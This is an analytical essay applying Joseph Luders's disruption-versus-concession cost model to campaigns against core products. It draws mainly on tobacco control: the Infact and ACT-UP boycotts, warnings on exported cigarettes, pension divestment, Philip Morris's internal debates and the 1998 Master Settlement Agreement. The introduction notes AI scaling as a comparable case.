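# Movements against industries whose core product was the target: tobacco, fossil fuels and the case of AI scaling

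## What makes a demand a threat to a company's core product?

Social movements have used boycotts to put pressure on businesses since at least the Boston Tea Party and the eighteenth-century British campaign against slavery, as King (2011) notes in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*. Most campaigns against companies want them to change how they behave, for instance to treat their workers better or withdraw an offensive advertisement. A smaller number want a company to stop selling its core product, or to sell much less of it. The two best-documented examples are tobacco control, the public-health movement against smoking, and fossil-fuel divestment, which urges universities, pension funds and other investors to sell their holdings in coal, oil and gas companies. Some campaigners now make what looks like the same sort of demand of artificial-intelligence companies, that they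 stop making their models more capable.

Whether a company gives in to a campaign depends on how much the campaign hurts it and how much giving in would hurt it. The political scientist Joseph Luders built a theory of movement success on that comparison, first in a 2006 article about how businesses responded to the US civil rights movement and then in a 2010 book, *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*.

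### Two costs and four responses

Earlier research on why movements win looked mostly at the movements themselves, for example at their use of violence or their outside support. Luders (2010) writes in the book's first chapter, *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes*, that the findings were often contradictory or inconclusive, and so starts from the target instead. The preface compares the target to someone who hears a mugger say "Your money or your life": "The transaction is coercive, but it is a transaction nevertheless." The victim weighs the threat against what they would lose by complying, and also wonders whether any bystander will step in.

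In that calculation, a *disruption cost* is what a company loses, or expects to lose, from a movement's actions if the company does not give in, such as sales lost to a boycott. A *concession cost* is what it loses, or expects to lose, by doing what the movement asks. The company has to estimate both in advance, so it can get either wrong. The same tactic can also hurt one target much more than another. Luders points out in the book's conclusion that targets measure these costs differently, since a cabinet will mostly count votes and power, while a company will mostly count money.

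Treating each cost as either low or high gives four combinations, and Luders assigns a typical response to each. The version below follows *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio's study of Northern Ireland.

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | *Conformer*: follows local custom | *Resister*: refuses, and keeps refusing |
| **High disruption cost** | *Accommodator*: gives the movement what it wants | *Vacillator*: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

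The historian Kevin Young writes in *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons* that the 1955 Montgomery bus boycott and the 1963 boycott of Birmingham businesses imposed major costs on white business owners. A shopkeeper in that position could be an accommodator, serving Black customers on equal terms while still selling the same goods.

Luders argues in *The Calculus of Compromise* that most white southerners preferred segregation, but few gained much from it economically or politically, so they would have lost little by giving it up. Organized resistance was therefore weak in most places, despite hostile public opinion. The fierce resistance came from interests with a lot to lose and little to fear from protest. A target can thus dislike a demand intensely without facing a high concession cost, and in Luders's theory the concession cost is the better predictor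 of what the target will do.

Some evidence from outside the American South supports this. *Dynamics of political protests*, a cross-national study of protests against governments between 1990 and 2014, found that states tended to respond with coercion when the protesters' demands carried high concession costs, and to accommodate them when disruption costs were high. Companies don't have police forces, so the result applies to them only by analogy.

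For companies, the closest evidence comes from boycotts. In past studies reviewed by King, at least a quarter of prominent boycotts won some concession. King distinguishes two kinds of disruption. *Market disruption* interferes with a company's ability to gain or use resources and shows up as a fall in its share price. *Mediated disruption* damages the company's image through third parties such as the press. Large firms are more exposed to both, while spare resources help a firm avoid market disruption.

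A quarter is a respectable success rate, but it doesn't measure the size of the concessions. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in a tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced plans to raise its spending with minority businesses by 35 percent, neither of which required it to sell fewer cars.

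### Core-product and procedural demands

A *core-product demand* would end or sharply shrink the product from which a company gets most of its revenue or value. A *procedural demand* concerns disclosure, testing, marketing or oversight, and leaves the product on sale. Jackson's demand of Toyota was procedural. A demand that a cigarette company print a health warning on its packets is also procedural, but a demand that it stop making cigarettes is a core-product demand.

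Whether a demand threatens a core product depends on the company. Ending cigarette sales would eliminate most of a cigarette manufacturer's business but only a small part of a supermarket's. The words "or value" matter because investors may value a company mainly for a product that doesn't yet earn much.

The boundary is blurry. A health warning that made half of all smokers quit would hurt tobacco companies more than many outright restrictions, and an advertising ban could fall on either side, depending on how much the advertising increases sales. The two terms are probably best treated as the ends of a scale of concession costs. Researchers writing for Political Violence at a Glance similarly grade protesters' demands on governments from low to high threat, with disputes over labor policy near the low end.

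A movement can make both kinds of demand partly because, as Luders writes in *Patterns of Regional Change*, movements are "disparate bundles of demands and tactics", each with its own mix of costs for the target. Civil rights activists who wanted to end segregation altogether also asked for seats at particular lunch counters, and in Greensboro they got them after several months of sit-ins. The mix also varies by place. Voter registration drives succeeded in Atlanta but failed badly in Greenwood.

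Campaigns also make procedural demands partly because these are the ones they can expect to win, and an organization that never wins anything will struggle to keep its supporters. Disclosure may also turn up evidence that later supports the larger demand.

Companies often respond to demands with procedural changes. According to a review by Giugni and Grasso (2019), *Economic Outcomes of Social Movements*, firms that face shareholder resolutions (proposals that investors put to a shareholder vote) tend to adopt what researchers call "social management devices", such as fuller disclosure and new internal structures for handling social policy. These changes can be real, but they leave the company selling the same product.

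### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose a firm is worth 100 to its owners. A movement wants it to add a warning label, which would cost the firm 2, and to stop selling its main product, which would cost 90. The firm's other business accounts for the remaining 10. The most damage the campaign can do is 5.

The firm agrees to the label because 2 is less than 5, but refuses to give up the product because 90 is much more than 5. The owners can be equally cynical, or equally sincere, in both decisions.

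This assumes that granting the label reduces the campaign's damage. If the campaigners carry on at full strength until the firm drops the product, the firm pays 2 for the label, still loses 5 to the campaign, and would have done better to refuse both demands. So the firm should compare the cost of a concession with the *reduction* in disruption it brings. Suppose the label satisfies enough supporters to cut the campaign's damage from 5 to 1. The firm then spends 2 to save 4. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer concessions that satisfy a movement's moderates, and campaigners who want the label need to make a believable promise to ease off afterwards.

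To win the larger demand, the campaign would have to threaten more than 90, eighteen times what it can manage. Campaigns can grow, but the loss they can threaten is limited because shareholders have limited liability and ordinarily can't lose more than the full value of their shares.

Write *V* for the value of the firm to its owners, *D* for the disruption cost and *C* for the concession cost. Owners who care only about money will concede when *D* is greater than *C*. But *D* can never exceed *V*. If a demand would cost some fraction of *V*, the campaign has to threaten a larger fraction:

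- A demand that costs 2 percent of the firm's value needs a threat to just over 2 percent.
- A demand that costs 90 percent needs a threat to more than 90 percent, and a campaign that can do that has nearly closed the firm already.
- A demand that costs everything is never worth granting. The owners lose everything at worst if they refuse, and by refusing they keep the chance that the campaign fades.

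Pressure alone will almost never be enough to win a demand that would cost a company nearly all its value. There are two exceptions. First, managers make the decision, and what they personally fear, such as disgrace or prison, has no fixed relation to the firm's value. Second, the cost of conceding can fall for reasons unconnected with the campaign. If a firm is worth 100 and its core product accounts for 90, giving up the product costs nine tenths of the firm's value. If customers drift away until the product is worth only 20, the firm is worth 30, and giving up the product is easier, though it still costs two thirds of the firm's value.

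The ceiling applies to bargains, where the company has to agree. A legislature can ban a product without the company's agreement, and a court can order a company to pay or to change its conduct. The prospect of a judgment can also lead companies to settle, as it did in the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement between 46 US states and the major cigarette companies.

### Conceding alone and conceding together

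The discussion so far has assumed that the firm has no competitors. When it has them, there are two concession costs to consider. The *unilateral* cost is what a company loses by conceding while its rivals carry on, and the *collective* cost is what it loses when the same rule binds all of them.

Suppose the movement adds a third demand, that the firm drop a popular flavor of its product. If the firm does this alone, everyone who likes the flavor buys it from a competitor, and the firm loses 30. If a law makes every seller drop it, most of those customers buy something still on sale, and the firm loses 4. The campaign can still do 5 worth of damage, which is less than the firm would lose by acting alone but more than it would lose under the law.

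| Demand (invented figures) | Cost if the firm acts alone | Cost if a rule binds all rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | 2 | 1 |
| Dropping one flavor | 30 | 4 |
| Leaving the product | 90 | 90 |

A common rule matters most in the middle row. The firm will not drop the flavor by itself, since 30 is more than 5, but it would rather accept the rule than keep fighting the campaign. A company in this position can refuse to act alone and still call for regulation without contradicting itself. But a company might also call for regulation because it expects no law to pass, and outsiders have difficulty telling which motive it has.

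A common rule does not change the bottom row, because under a ban the firm loses its customers even though no competitor takes them. The firm therefore has a strong interest in preventing a ban. If lobbying would lower the chance of one by ten percentage points, it is worth 9 to the firm, nearly twice what the whole campaign can cost it. A common rule thus makes partial limits much less costly for companies to accept but barely reduces the cost of a ban.

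All of this supposes that the rule really does bind everyone. Smugglers and foreign sellers push the collective cost back towards the unilateral one.

Rivals also reduce what the movement gains. If one company drops a product and its customers switch to competitors, the harm that worried the campaigners continues at almost the same level, even though they have won the most expensive concession the company could make.

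### The minister who did not waver

Everything above assumes that targets decide how to respond by calculating what they stand to lose. Turner and De Fazio used cabinet minutes and letters to test that assumption on the government of Northern Ireland in 1968. They found that it held for most of the ministers but not for one.

The civil rights movement in Northern Ireland wanted public housing allocated fairly and "one man, one vote" in local elections, where the right to vote depended on property. On 5 October 1968, police with batons charged a march in Derry while an Irish television crew filmed. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, then threatened to cut off money and impose voting reform from London. The disruption therefore threatened the Northern Ireland government with serious harm. Conceding would also harm it seriously, because full voting rights would anger the loyalist Protestants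 who kept it in power and enfranchise more Catholics who opposed it.

Luders's table predicts wavering here, and the prime minister of Northern Ireland, Terence O'Neill, and most of his cabinet did waver. The government banned marches in Derry, then on 22 November announced a Five-Point Plan that covered housing and a complaints ombudsman but left out universal suffrage in local elections. The plan divided the movement. Moderate groups called a truce, while the student-led People's Democracy planned another march. The partial concession reduced the conflict without ending it, much as the label does in the worked example.

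William Craig, the minister of home affairs, faced the same pressures but never gave in. He pushed for the ban on marches although the police had not advised one, and he defended the government's emergency powers to Wilson in person. He lost his cabinet post as a result but kept opposing the movement for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that ideology and emotion should be considered alongside material costs.

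They also reply that Craig may have been seeking power elsewhere, as a leader of hard-line loyalists, in which case resistance may have benefited him after all. This reply saves the theory but weakens it, because if any stubborn act can count as long-range ambition, the theory rules out very little. It is informative only when someone estimates the costs before seeing the response.

It seems more useful to ask how much conviction it would take to change a decision. If the owners of the firm in the invented example detest the campaigners so much that giving in feels like losing another 4, they would lose 6 by accepting the label. That is more than the 5 they would lose to the campaign, so their ideology leads them to refuse. For owners to give up the main product out of sympathy with the movement, they would have to value a clear conscience at more than 85.

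## What did pressure alone win from cigarette companies?

Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the big US cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents, so outsiders can read what harm executives privately expected from each campaign. Researchers, many of them at the University of California, San Francisco, have used them to reconstruct how the companies reacted to boycotts, shareholder votes and divestment. Most of the studies concern one company, Philip Morris, and most of their authors support tobacco control.

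*Cowboys, cancer, kids, and cash flow* (Blum 1992), a doctor's account of Philip Morris's 1992 annual meeting, reports that most of the company's 3,000 products were food, but food brought in only 30 percent of profits and tobacco well over 60. Marlboro alone earned far more than the whole food business. Luders's theory predicts that a company with this much to lose would refuse to give up cigarettes. Most campaigners asked for less than that, and what they got depended on how much it would cost the company.

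### Boycotts

A boycott of cigarettes has an obvious weakness: only smokers can join it, and most of them are addicted. The most prominent tobacco boycott of the period therefore went after food. Philip Morris owned Kraft, and its competitor RJ Reynolds owned Nabisco. Georgians Against Smoking Pollution started the boycott in 1984, Stop Teenage Addiction to Tobacco took it up in 1990, and Infact, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses, adopted it in 1994. Infact made five demands of the companies:

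- stop marketing that appeals to young people
- stop spreading tobacco addiction internationally
- stop interfering in public policy on tobacco and health
- stop deceiving people about the dangers of smoking
- pay the health-care costs of the tobacco epidemic

More than 200 organizations endorsed the boycott at its height. In a 2000 survey, 16 percent of respondents familiar with Philip Morris said they had boycotted its products in the past year. That figure could include people who avoided only one brand of cheese as well as people who avoided everything Kraft makes. Philip Morris monitored the campaign closely and in 1994 judged the damage "more perceptual than actual", but that assessment doesn't cover the boycott's later years.

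Infact ended the boycott in June 2003 and declared victory, citing a new international treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Offen, Smith and Malone (2005) found in *The perimetric boycott* that the companies had met none of the five demands.

At least two of the demands would have been very expensive. Smokers' medical bills are enormous, and John Slade, an addiction specialist, calculated that Philip Morris made $190 million in 1991 from cigarettes sold to minors, some of whom would go on buying them for decades. The cost model predicts a refusal, but this case is a weak test of the model because the demands were also badly designed. For example, nobody could have checked whether the industry had stopped influencing policy, so even a willing company would have struggled to show it had complied.

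Philip Morris did settle a different boycott after about a year. In April 1990 the Washington chapter of ACT-UP, a network of AIDS activists, called for a boycott of Marlboro because the company funded Jesse Helms, the Senate's leading opponent of AIDS funding and gay rights. The San Francisco chapter added Miller beer, a Philip Morris brand that sold well in gay bars. By September the boycott had reached more than 30 cities.

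*From adversary to target market* (Offen, Smith and Malone, 2003) collects executives' differing accounts of the damage. The company's president told a corporate conference that some distributors of Miller Lite had lost 20 percent of their sales. A vice president wrote in a memo that the loss was 5,000 cases of beer a week, with no measurable effect on cigarettes. Both could be right if a few cities accounted for most of the losses.

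In May 1991 Philip Morris promised large donations to AIDS causes, and the Washington chapter called off the boycott. A company executive later put the agreed sum at $1.2 million. Philip Morris kept funding Helms, although the boycott's main demand had been that it stop. Michael Petrelis, one of the boycott's leaders, argued that the money would keep friends alive. Bill Dobbs of the New York chapter objected that seventy groups had endorsed the boycott but only two had signed the agreement.

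Philip Morris refused the demand to drop Helms, even though dropping him would have saved it money. The company said it backed him only because he supported tobacco, and a friendly senator could be worth much more to a cigarette company than the donations he received. The cost of conceding therefore included losing whatever protection he gave to its core product.

The AIDS donations, however, may have paid for themselves. Philip Morris placed its first cigarette advertisements in a gay publication in 1992 and was running focus groups with gay men by 1994. Offen and colleagues regard this new market as the boycott's main legacy. The company might have found it without the boycott, since other large firms were then starting to advertise to gay customers.

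In one of the few successful boycotts of cigarettes themselves, the boycotters wanted a company to sell more of them. British American Tobacco had agreed to Arab demands to keep certain brands out of Israel. American Jews began boycotting its US subsidiary, Brown & Williamson, in 1956, and the company gave in five years later.

Campaigners did better when they pressured the cigarette companies' allies instead of the companies themselves. The Gay and Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation (GLAAD) let Brown & Williamson sponsor Lucky Strike smoking lounges at its fundraising banquets. A gay tobacco-control group called CLASH tried to negotiate, then demonstrated at the 2001 San Francisco banquet and made a documentary about the lounge, but the lounges were still there in 2002. CLASH then organized an email protest, several longtime donors threatened to withhold their support, and GLAAD removed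 the lounges in 2003.

Offen and colleagues call this a *perimetric boycott*. Campaigners boycott an institution that supports or profits from an industry, and ask only that it cut the tie. Offen helped to found both CLASH and GLAAD. Campaigners don't expect the institution to lobby the cigarette company for them, so they can win even if the company concedes nothing. GLAAD depended much more on its donors than on any one sponsor, which made it a natural accommodator in Luders's terms.

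Brown & Williamson lost little, and the study doesn't measure whether anyone smoked less. Supporters of perimetric boycotts hope that many such losses will isolate the industry and weaken it politically. That seems plausible, but the GLAAD case isn't enough to show it.

### Health warnings on exported cigarettes

Michael Crosby, a Capuchin priest whose order invested in stocks to fund its work with the poor, brought shareholder resolutions against Philip Morris for years. Starting in 1988, he and other activist shareholders pressed US cigarette companies to put American-style health warnings on the packs they sold abroad.

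Philip Morris objected that it already obeyed the law in each country, and that extra warnings would make its cigarettes look more dangerous than its competitors'. A company that adds warnings alone could lose customers, since a worried smoker may switch from Marlboro to a brand without one.

By December 1991, however, executives were presenting the board with a plan to print the warnings on every pack, wherever it was sold and whatever competitors did. Wander and Malone's *Making the tobacco industry give in* lists the reasons the company had little to lose. Almost 90 percent of the cigarettes it sold abroad already had to carry some warning, printing would cost very little, and the company's lawyers saw no added legal risk.

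The plan also had benefits for Philip Morris. Universities and other institutional investors had been citing its marketing practices when they discussed selling their shares in the company, and the warnings would remove that complaint. The company could present itself as a good corporate citizen that didn't need governments to regulate it. Crosby withdrew his latest resolution, and a colleague read out his thanks at the 1992 annual meeting.

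The episode closely resembles the warning label in the worked example, where a firm makes a small concession to satisfy its more moderate critics. It also shows that a company's public objections are a poor guide to how much it would lose by conceding. Philip Morris defended its refusal for about three years before deciding it would give up very little by agreeing.

Smokers seem to have gained very little too. *Making big tobacco give in* (Wander and Malone, 2006), a more detailed study of the campaign, found that the labels did not deter smoking and that many smokers in some countries could not read them, according to California Healthline. Public Citizen's *U.S. Cigarette Companies Fail to Warn Foreign Smokers of Dangers* describes a Marlboro pack from Japan whose only warning was the Japanese government's advice not to smoke too much. The company apparently added no stronger warning where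 a country already required a weak one.

Wander and Malone conclude that the most worthwhile thing to negotiate with a tobacco company might be a plan to end the for-profit manufacture and sale of tobacco. Under the cost model, companies would refuse outright, so in practice their conclusion comes close to advising activists not to negotiate.

The resolutions that Philip Morris opposed failed. At the 1992 shareholder meeting, Greg Connolly, a Massachusetts health official, asked the company to study how its advertising affected young people. Wayne McLaren, a former Marlboro model with inoperable lung cancer, seconded the proposal. It received 6.58 percent of the votes, enough to bring it back the following year. The demand was procedural and the study would have cost little, but its findings could have been very expensive for a company facing lawsuits and regulation. The chief executive,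 Michael Miles, told shareholders that the company would do nothing to "diminish our viability" in tobacco, beer or food.

### The fight over pension funds

Tobacco-control advocates began urging public investment and pension funds to sell their tobacco shares in 1990. Wander and Malone (2007), in *Keeping Public Institutions Invested in Tobacco*, set out three questions that advocates raised:

- Is it ethical to pay for public spending with profits from a product that causes addiction and disease?
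- Is it good social policy to earn money from a product that raises health-care costs and makes workers less productive?
- Is it financially wise to invest in an industry that faces more and more lawsuits and regulation?

When states began suing the cigarette companies in 1994, advocates could also point out that some of those states were investing in the companies they were suing.

Philip Morris led the opposition to divestment. It insisted that fund managers had to act only in the interest of their beneficiaries, which meant seeking high returns and leaving public health to others. This was a strong argument because tobacco shares had been very profitable, and it appealed to trustees who worried about their legal duties. The Motley Fool reported in 1997 that the Massachusetts treasurer would not vote to divest unless the law changed. The 1974 federal law on private pensions requires managers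 to invest solely for beneficiaries. It does not bind public funds, but many follow its main rules.

Philip Morris also had links to people trustees turned to for advice. Wander and Malone describe relationships connecting its strategy against divestment with Richard Koppes, a well-known expert on funds, and with Wilshire Associates, an investment consultancy hired in 1996 to analyze the case for keeping tobacco shares.

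Only seven states divested, although advocates got divestment discussed in at least 18 others and in various cities and counties. Pension funds, like GLAAD, had ties to the tobacco companies but were outside the industry, and divestment asked them only to cut a tie. But GLAAD could drop a sponsor without breaking any rule, whereas a trustee who sold a profitable stock might face a complaint from pensioners. Philip Morris made divestment look riskier to trustees by stressing that possibility, which was much easier than answering the ethical argument.

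### Philip Morris considers leaving tobacco

Philip Morris gave campaigners the concessions that cost it little and refused the rest. But in the same years, its most senior executives seriously discussed leaving the cigarette business.

In 1990 the vice chairman, William Murray, wrote that tobacco could be a dying industry and that the company's future lay mainly in food. He recommended spending two years trying to improve the business climate, and thought the company should get rid of tobacco if that failed. A board member, William Donaldson, raised the question of a split again in 1993. In 1994 executives formally proposed separating the food and tobacco businesses. All of senior management supported the proposal, including Miles, who had told shareholders two years earlier that he would do nothing to weaken the company's position in tobacco.

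Their reasons were partly financial. Investors pay more for a dollar of profit from a food company than from a tobacco company, and they valued Philip Morris as a tobacco company. To use invented figures, if food companies sold for 15 times their yearly profit and Philip Morris for 10 times, a food company earning $1 billion a year would cost Philip Morris $15 billion but add only $10 billion to its value. Stock analysts also told the company that fear of lawsuits led their clients to pay about 40 percent less for its shares.

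Other reasons had more to do with the anti-smoking movement. The company ranked below Exxon in its own polls, even after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Executives worried that morale was falling despite high profits, and some employees of Kraft, which Philip Morris had bought in 1988, disliked working for a cigarette company. In explaining his support for the split, Miles mentioned hostile media coverage, the "barrage of litigation", and Infact's boycott, which he considered the first serious one against the company's other products.

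The boycott therefore mattered more than Infact's unmet demands suggest. It is hard to say how much more, because managers who want a board to approve a big change have reason to list every threat they can think of. The lawsuits were probably a bigger factor, so this was not a case of pressure alone.

In the debate, no one at Philip Morris was proposing to stop making Marlboros. A competitor would gladly have bought the tobacco business if the company had sold it, and the same shareholders would have owned both halves if the company had split in two. The debate is therefore a weaker objection than it looks to the cost model, which implies that a company won't give up a product that provides most of its profits.

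Selling the business or splitting it off costs a firm much less than closing it. In the worked example, the firm loses 90 if it shuts down its main product, while the campaign can do at most 5 in damage. If the firm can sell the product to a competitor for 87, it loses only 3, so leaving becomes a sensible response to a fairly weak campaign. A split might cost the owners nothing. Philip Morris's share price rose when it announced in April 1994 that it was considering one.

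The drawback of a spin-off for campaigners is that people can go on smoking just as much. When Altria split off its foreign cigarette business as Philip Morris International in 2008, both companies continued to sell cigarettes.

Still, if Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company, had left the business, it might have helped the movement in the long run. The public would have seen that even a very profitable tobacco business was not worth the trouble, and the company would no longer have used its political influence to defend smoking.

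The plan lasted about a month. The board argued bitterly over it on May 25, and the company dropped it on the advice of its outside lawyers. The lawyers may have feared that people suing over cigarettes would accuse the company of moving the food business out of their reach. Miles stepped down soon afterwards. Murray, despite his earlier doubts about tobacco, became chairman, and another tobacco veteran, Geoffrey Bible, became chief executive.

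Philip Morris chose instead to keep repairing its image, as it had been doing since 1989. This was much cheaper than leaving tobacco, and there was some evidence that it would help. In surveys, the company's rating rose from the low 30s to between 55 and 63 out of 100 when pollsters attached qualities such as community commitment to its name. An unnamed company with the same qualities scored 75 to 80, so cigarettes still lowered the rating by at least 12 points. In 2001 Philip Morris announced that its parent company would be renamed Altria.

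### Dividing the opposition

In 1995 the company also began Project Sunrise, a plan to keep both smoking and itself socially acceptable over the following decade. One part, which executives called "Fair Play", dealt with the tobacco-control movement. In a document quoted in TobaccoTactics' *Project Sunrise*, the company attributed the movement's strength to its funding, credibility and unity. It proposed to attack all three, and to weaken the movement's unity by trying to "drive a wedge between various anti groups".

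In 1996 Joshua Slavitt, a policy director at Philip Morris, described how the company might deal with tobacco-control organizations. It would collect information on them, rank them from moderate to extreme, and offer to work with the moderates on laws against selling cigarettes to minors. The company could advertise the partnership if a group accepted, or suggest that the group's real aim was prohibition if it refused. Slavitt hoped the offers would also set the groups against each other.

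Slavitt had found a concession that would cost almost nothing, because research suggested that such laws did little to reduce youth smoking. The plan also shows that a company can lower its disruption cost without conceding anything, by cutting its opponents' funding or getting them to quarrel.

It is less clear how well the plan worked. Consultants built the database of organizations. The national office of 4-H, a youth organization, accepted money for an anti-smoking program in 1998, but many state and local clubs turned it down after tobacco-control groups objected. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a major funder of tobacco control, refused to meet the company. Opinion articles calling the movement extreme were drafted, but apparently no newspaper published them.

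The share of Americans with a favorable view of Philip Morris rose from 23 percent in 1999 to 39 percent in 2000. The company was advertising heavily to improve its image at the time, so the rise cannot be credited to Project Sunrise alone.

### The search for social value

In 2000 Mike Szymanczyk, the chief executive of Philip Morris USA, created a task force of 23 senior employees and consultants to work out what a socially responsible cigarette company would do. Management chose the employees for their progressive thinking, and Szymanczyk wanted them to treat nothing as off-limits. *The Big WHY*, McDaniel and Malone's 2012 account, takes its title from the task force's name for its hardest question, which was what the company contributed to society. A senior manager admitted that only smokers saw any social value in the product.

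Some of the group's ideas were quite radical. Members considered apologizing for the company's past, partly because people in focus groups said they wanted an apology, and advertising only to adults who had already decided to smoke. The company's legal reviewer was unenthusiastic about a suggestion to explain the risks of smoking more clearly, saying the existing warnings were adequate.

Over several months in 2001, the task force and senior management rewrote a statement of principles. The commitment on marketing changed as follows:

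| Draft | What the company would commit itself to |
|---|---|
| April 2 | Marketing that suits the health risks and is "minimally visible to minors" |
| April 11 | Looking for ways to make its marketing less visible |
| April 22 | Marketing to adult smokers "responsibly" |
| May 21 | Not appealing to nonsmokers, and encouraging smokers who want to quit |
| May 25 | Not advocating smoking or discouraging quitting |
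| November 11 | Marketing responsibly "to adults who choose to smoke" |

The wording became stronger for a few days in May, but the final version would have allowed almost anything the company was already doing. A promise to benefit future generations also disappeared from the statement, and a promise to provide returns to the parent company replaced the phrase "social value". The idea of an apology never reached the final recommendations.

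McDaniel and Malone can't say why particular ideas failed, though changes tended to follow reviews by senior management. Cost is the most likely explanation. An advertising policy that reached only existing smokers would have cut off the supply of new customers, and an apology might have helped people who were suing the company. The expensive proposals failed even though some members of the task force seem to have been sincere and they had the chief executive's support.

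In July 2001 the task force recommended prioritizing secondhand smoke, cigarette litter, and better management of suppliers. About ten years later, the company's website described its work on litter and sustainable farming but had nothing on secondhand smoke.

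## What did laws and lawsuits make cigarette companies give up?

Philip Morris could reject its own task force's ideas, but it had to obey acts of Congress. Even so, the first two federal laws on cigarettes helped the industry about as much as they hurt it.

### Two early laws

In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The next year Congress ordered manufacturers to print "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" on every pack. The same law also protected the companies from stricter rules. It kept states and cities from requiring a stronger label and, for several years, kept the Federal Trade Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements, as the commission had planned to do. The label also helped the companies in court, where their lawyers could argue that every smoker had seen the warning on the pack.

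Congress then banned cigarette commercials from radio and television, starting in January 1971. Since 1967, regulators had made stations that carried the commercials give free time to anti-smoking messages. When the commercials ended, most of the messages did too, and cigarette sales per person, which had been falling, rose for a while.

The ban also saved the companies money. In *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, the economists Viscusi and Hersch (2010) describe advertising as a prisoners' dilemma. Each company advertises partly to take customers from the others, so all of them might earn more if they all stopped, but antitrust law forbids them to agree on it. In 1969 the companies had offered to stop broadcast advertising together if Congress would exempt them from that law. Stopping together cost each company far less than stopping alone would have, and it may have left them better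 off.

### Why smokers kept losing

A smoker first sued a US cigarette company in 1954. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* reports that for more than 40 years afterwards, the industry boasted that it had never lost a case. Its lawyers argued that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it.

Cigarette companies also made suing extremely expensive. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* describes this as a deliberate strategy to deter other plaintiffs. It made sense for a company to spend millions on a case because one defeat might encourage thousands of other smokers to sue, but it didn't for a smoker who hoped to win a few hundred thousand dollars.

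Among the early lawsuits against cigarette companies, the one brought by the family of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker who died of lung cancer, came closest to collecting damages. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 in 1988, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal labeling law blocked some of the family's claims, and the family soon dropped the case.

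### The states sue

Mississippi got around the argument about choice by suing the companies for what it had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The docket number of this first state claim, 94-1429, places it in 1994, although Viscusi and Hersch date it to 1995.

When a state sued, the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke and accepted the risk. The state could also combine thousands of patients' medical bills in one lawsuit. Private law firms did much of the work in return for a share of the winnings. In Mississippi, their share came to $1.43 billion.

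The states were still far from certain to win. Like individual smokers, they had to prove that the companies had behaved wrongfully, and they sought a kind of compensation that no state had won before. A court dismissed Iowa's case. Alabama's lawyers advised against suing, partly because they considered the legal theory weak.

The size of the loss was also open to question. Viscusi had estimated that smoking saved American governments and insurers a net 32 cents a pack, because smokers die younger and collect less in pensions. Mississippi asked the court to exclude this argument before the companies had raised it. In its memorandum, the state called the argument "ghoulish" and compared it to robbing the graves of dead smokers. The moral objection is hard to dispute, but a court would normally count savings as well as costs in a lawsuit about the state's finances. No court in the state cases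 reached a verdict on the damages.

### Leaked documents and a defector

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers reported on internal documents that Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied while working for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson. In one, from 1963, the company's general counsel had written that nicotine was an addictive drug and that the company was in the business of selling it.

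The companies had good reason to deny that smoking was addictive. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a memo from their trade association that called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", since a company can hardly defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker is addicted. In October 1997 Philip Morris conceded to a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions".

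By then Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, had stopped fighting the lawsuits alongside the others. It settled with several states in 1996. In 1997 it settled with more than twenty, admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and agreed to hand over documents, including some about the industry's joint legal strategy.

Liggett had much more to gain from settling than its bigger competitors. It had only 1.3 percent of the US cigarette market in 1997, so its legal bills were large relative to its sales and a single big verdict could have bankrupted it. Its controlling owner, Bennett LeBow, had also been trying to gain control of RJR Nabisco and hoped that a settlement would appeal to RJR Nabisco's shareholders. Liggett's admissions made it harder for the other companies to keep denying the same facts in court, but did not require Liggett to sell fewer cigarettes.

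### The deal that Congress changed

In June 1997 the companies and the state attorneys general announced a national agreement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, limit their marketing, and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return they wanted protection from class actions, in which many people sue together, and from punitive damages, which juries award to punish a defendant.

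Only Congress could grant that protection. Many public-health advocates opposed it, and later drafts of the legislation removed it and raised the payments. The companies withdrew their support and advertised heavily against Senator John McCain's bill, which failed in the Senate in June 1998.

The companies' reversal fits the cost model. They had been willing to pay a great deal to reduce their legal risk sharply, but under the revised bill they would have paid more and still faced the lawsuits.

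The attorneys general then negotiated a smaller agreement that did not need Congress's approval. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls it "much watered-down". The table compares it with the failed bill, as the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services describes it.

| | Failed 1998 bill | 1998 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation by the FDA | Broad powers over manufacturing, distribution and marketing | None |
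| Youth smoking | Penalties of up to $2 billion a year if it did not fall by 30 percent in 5 years and 60 percent in 10 | No targets |
| Money for tobacco control | $2.5 billion a year set aside | States could spend their payments on anything |
| Marketing | Tighter limits | Some limits |

Campaigners who held out for a tougher law ended up with a weaker agreement. But they avoided giving the companies legal protection, and this proved very valuable.

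### The 1998 settlement

Four states with well-advanced cases settled separately first, for a total of $36.8 billion. On November 23, 1998, the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, worth $206 billion over 25 years. Another $7 billion or so for enforcement, education and a new anti-smoking foundation brought the total to roughly $250 billion. The annual payments continue beyond the 25 years for as long as the companies sell cigarettes in the United States.

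The companies also agreed to:

- stop aiming advertisements at young people and using cartoon characters
- give up billboards, branded merchandise and paid appearances in films
- limit their sponsorship of events
- close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, their two main trade associations
- stop lobbying against measures to reduce youth smoking

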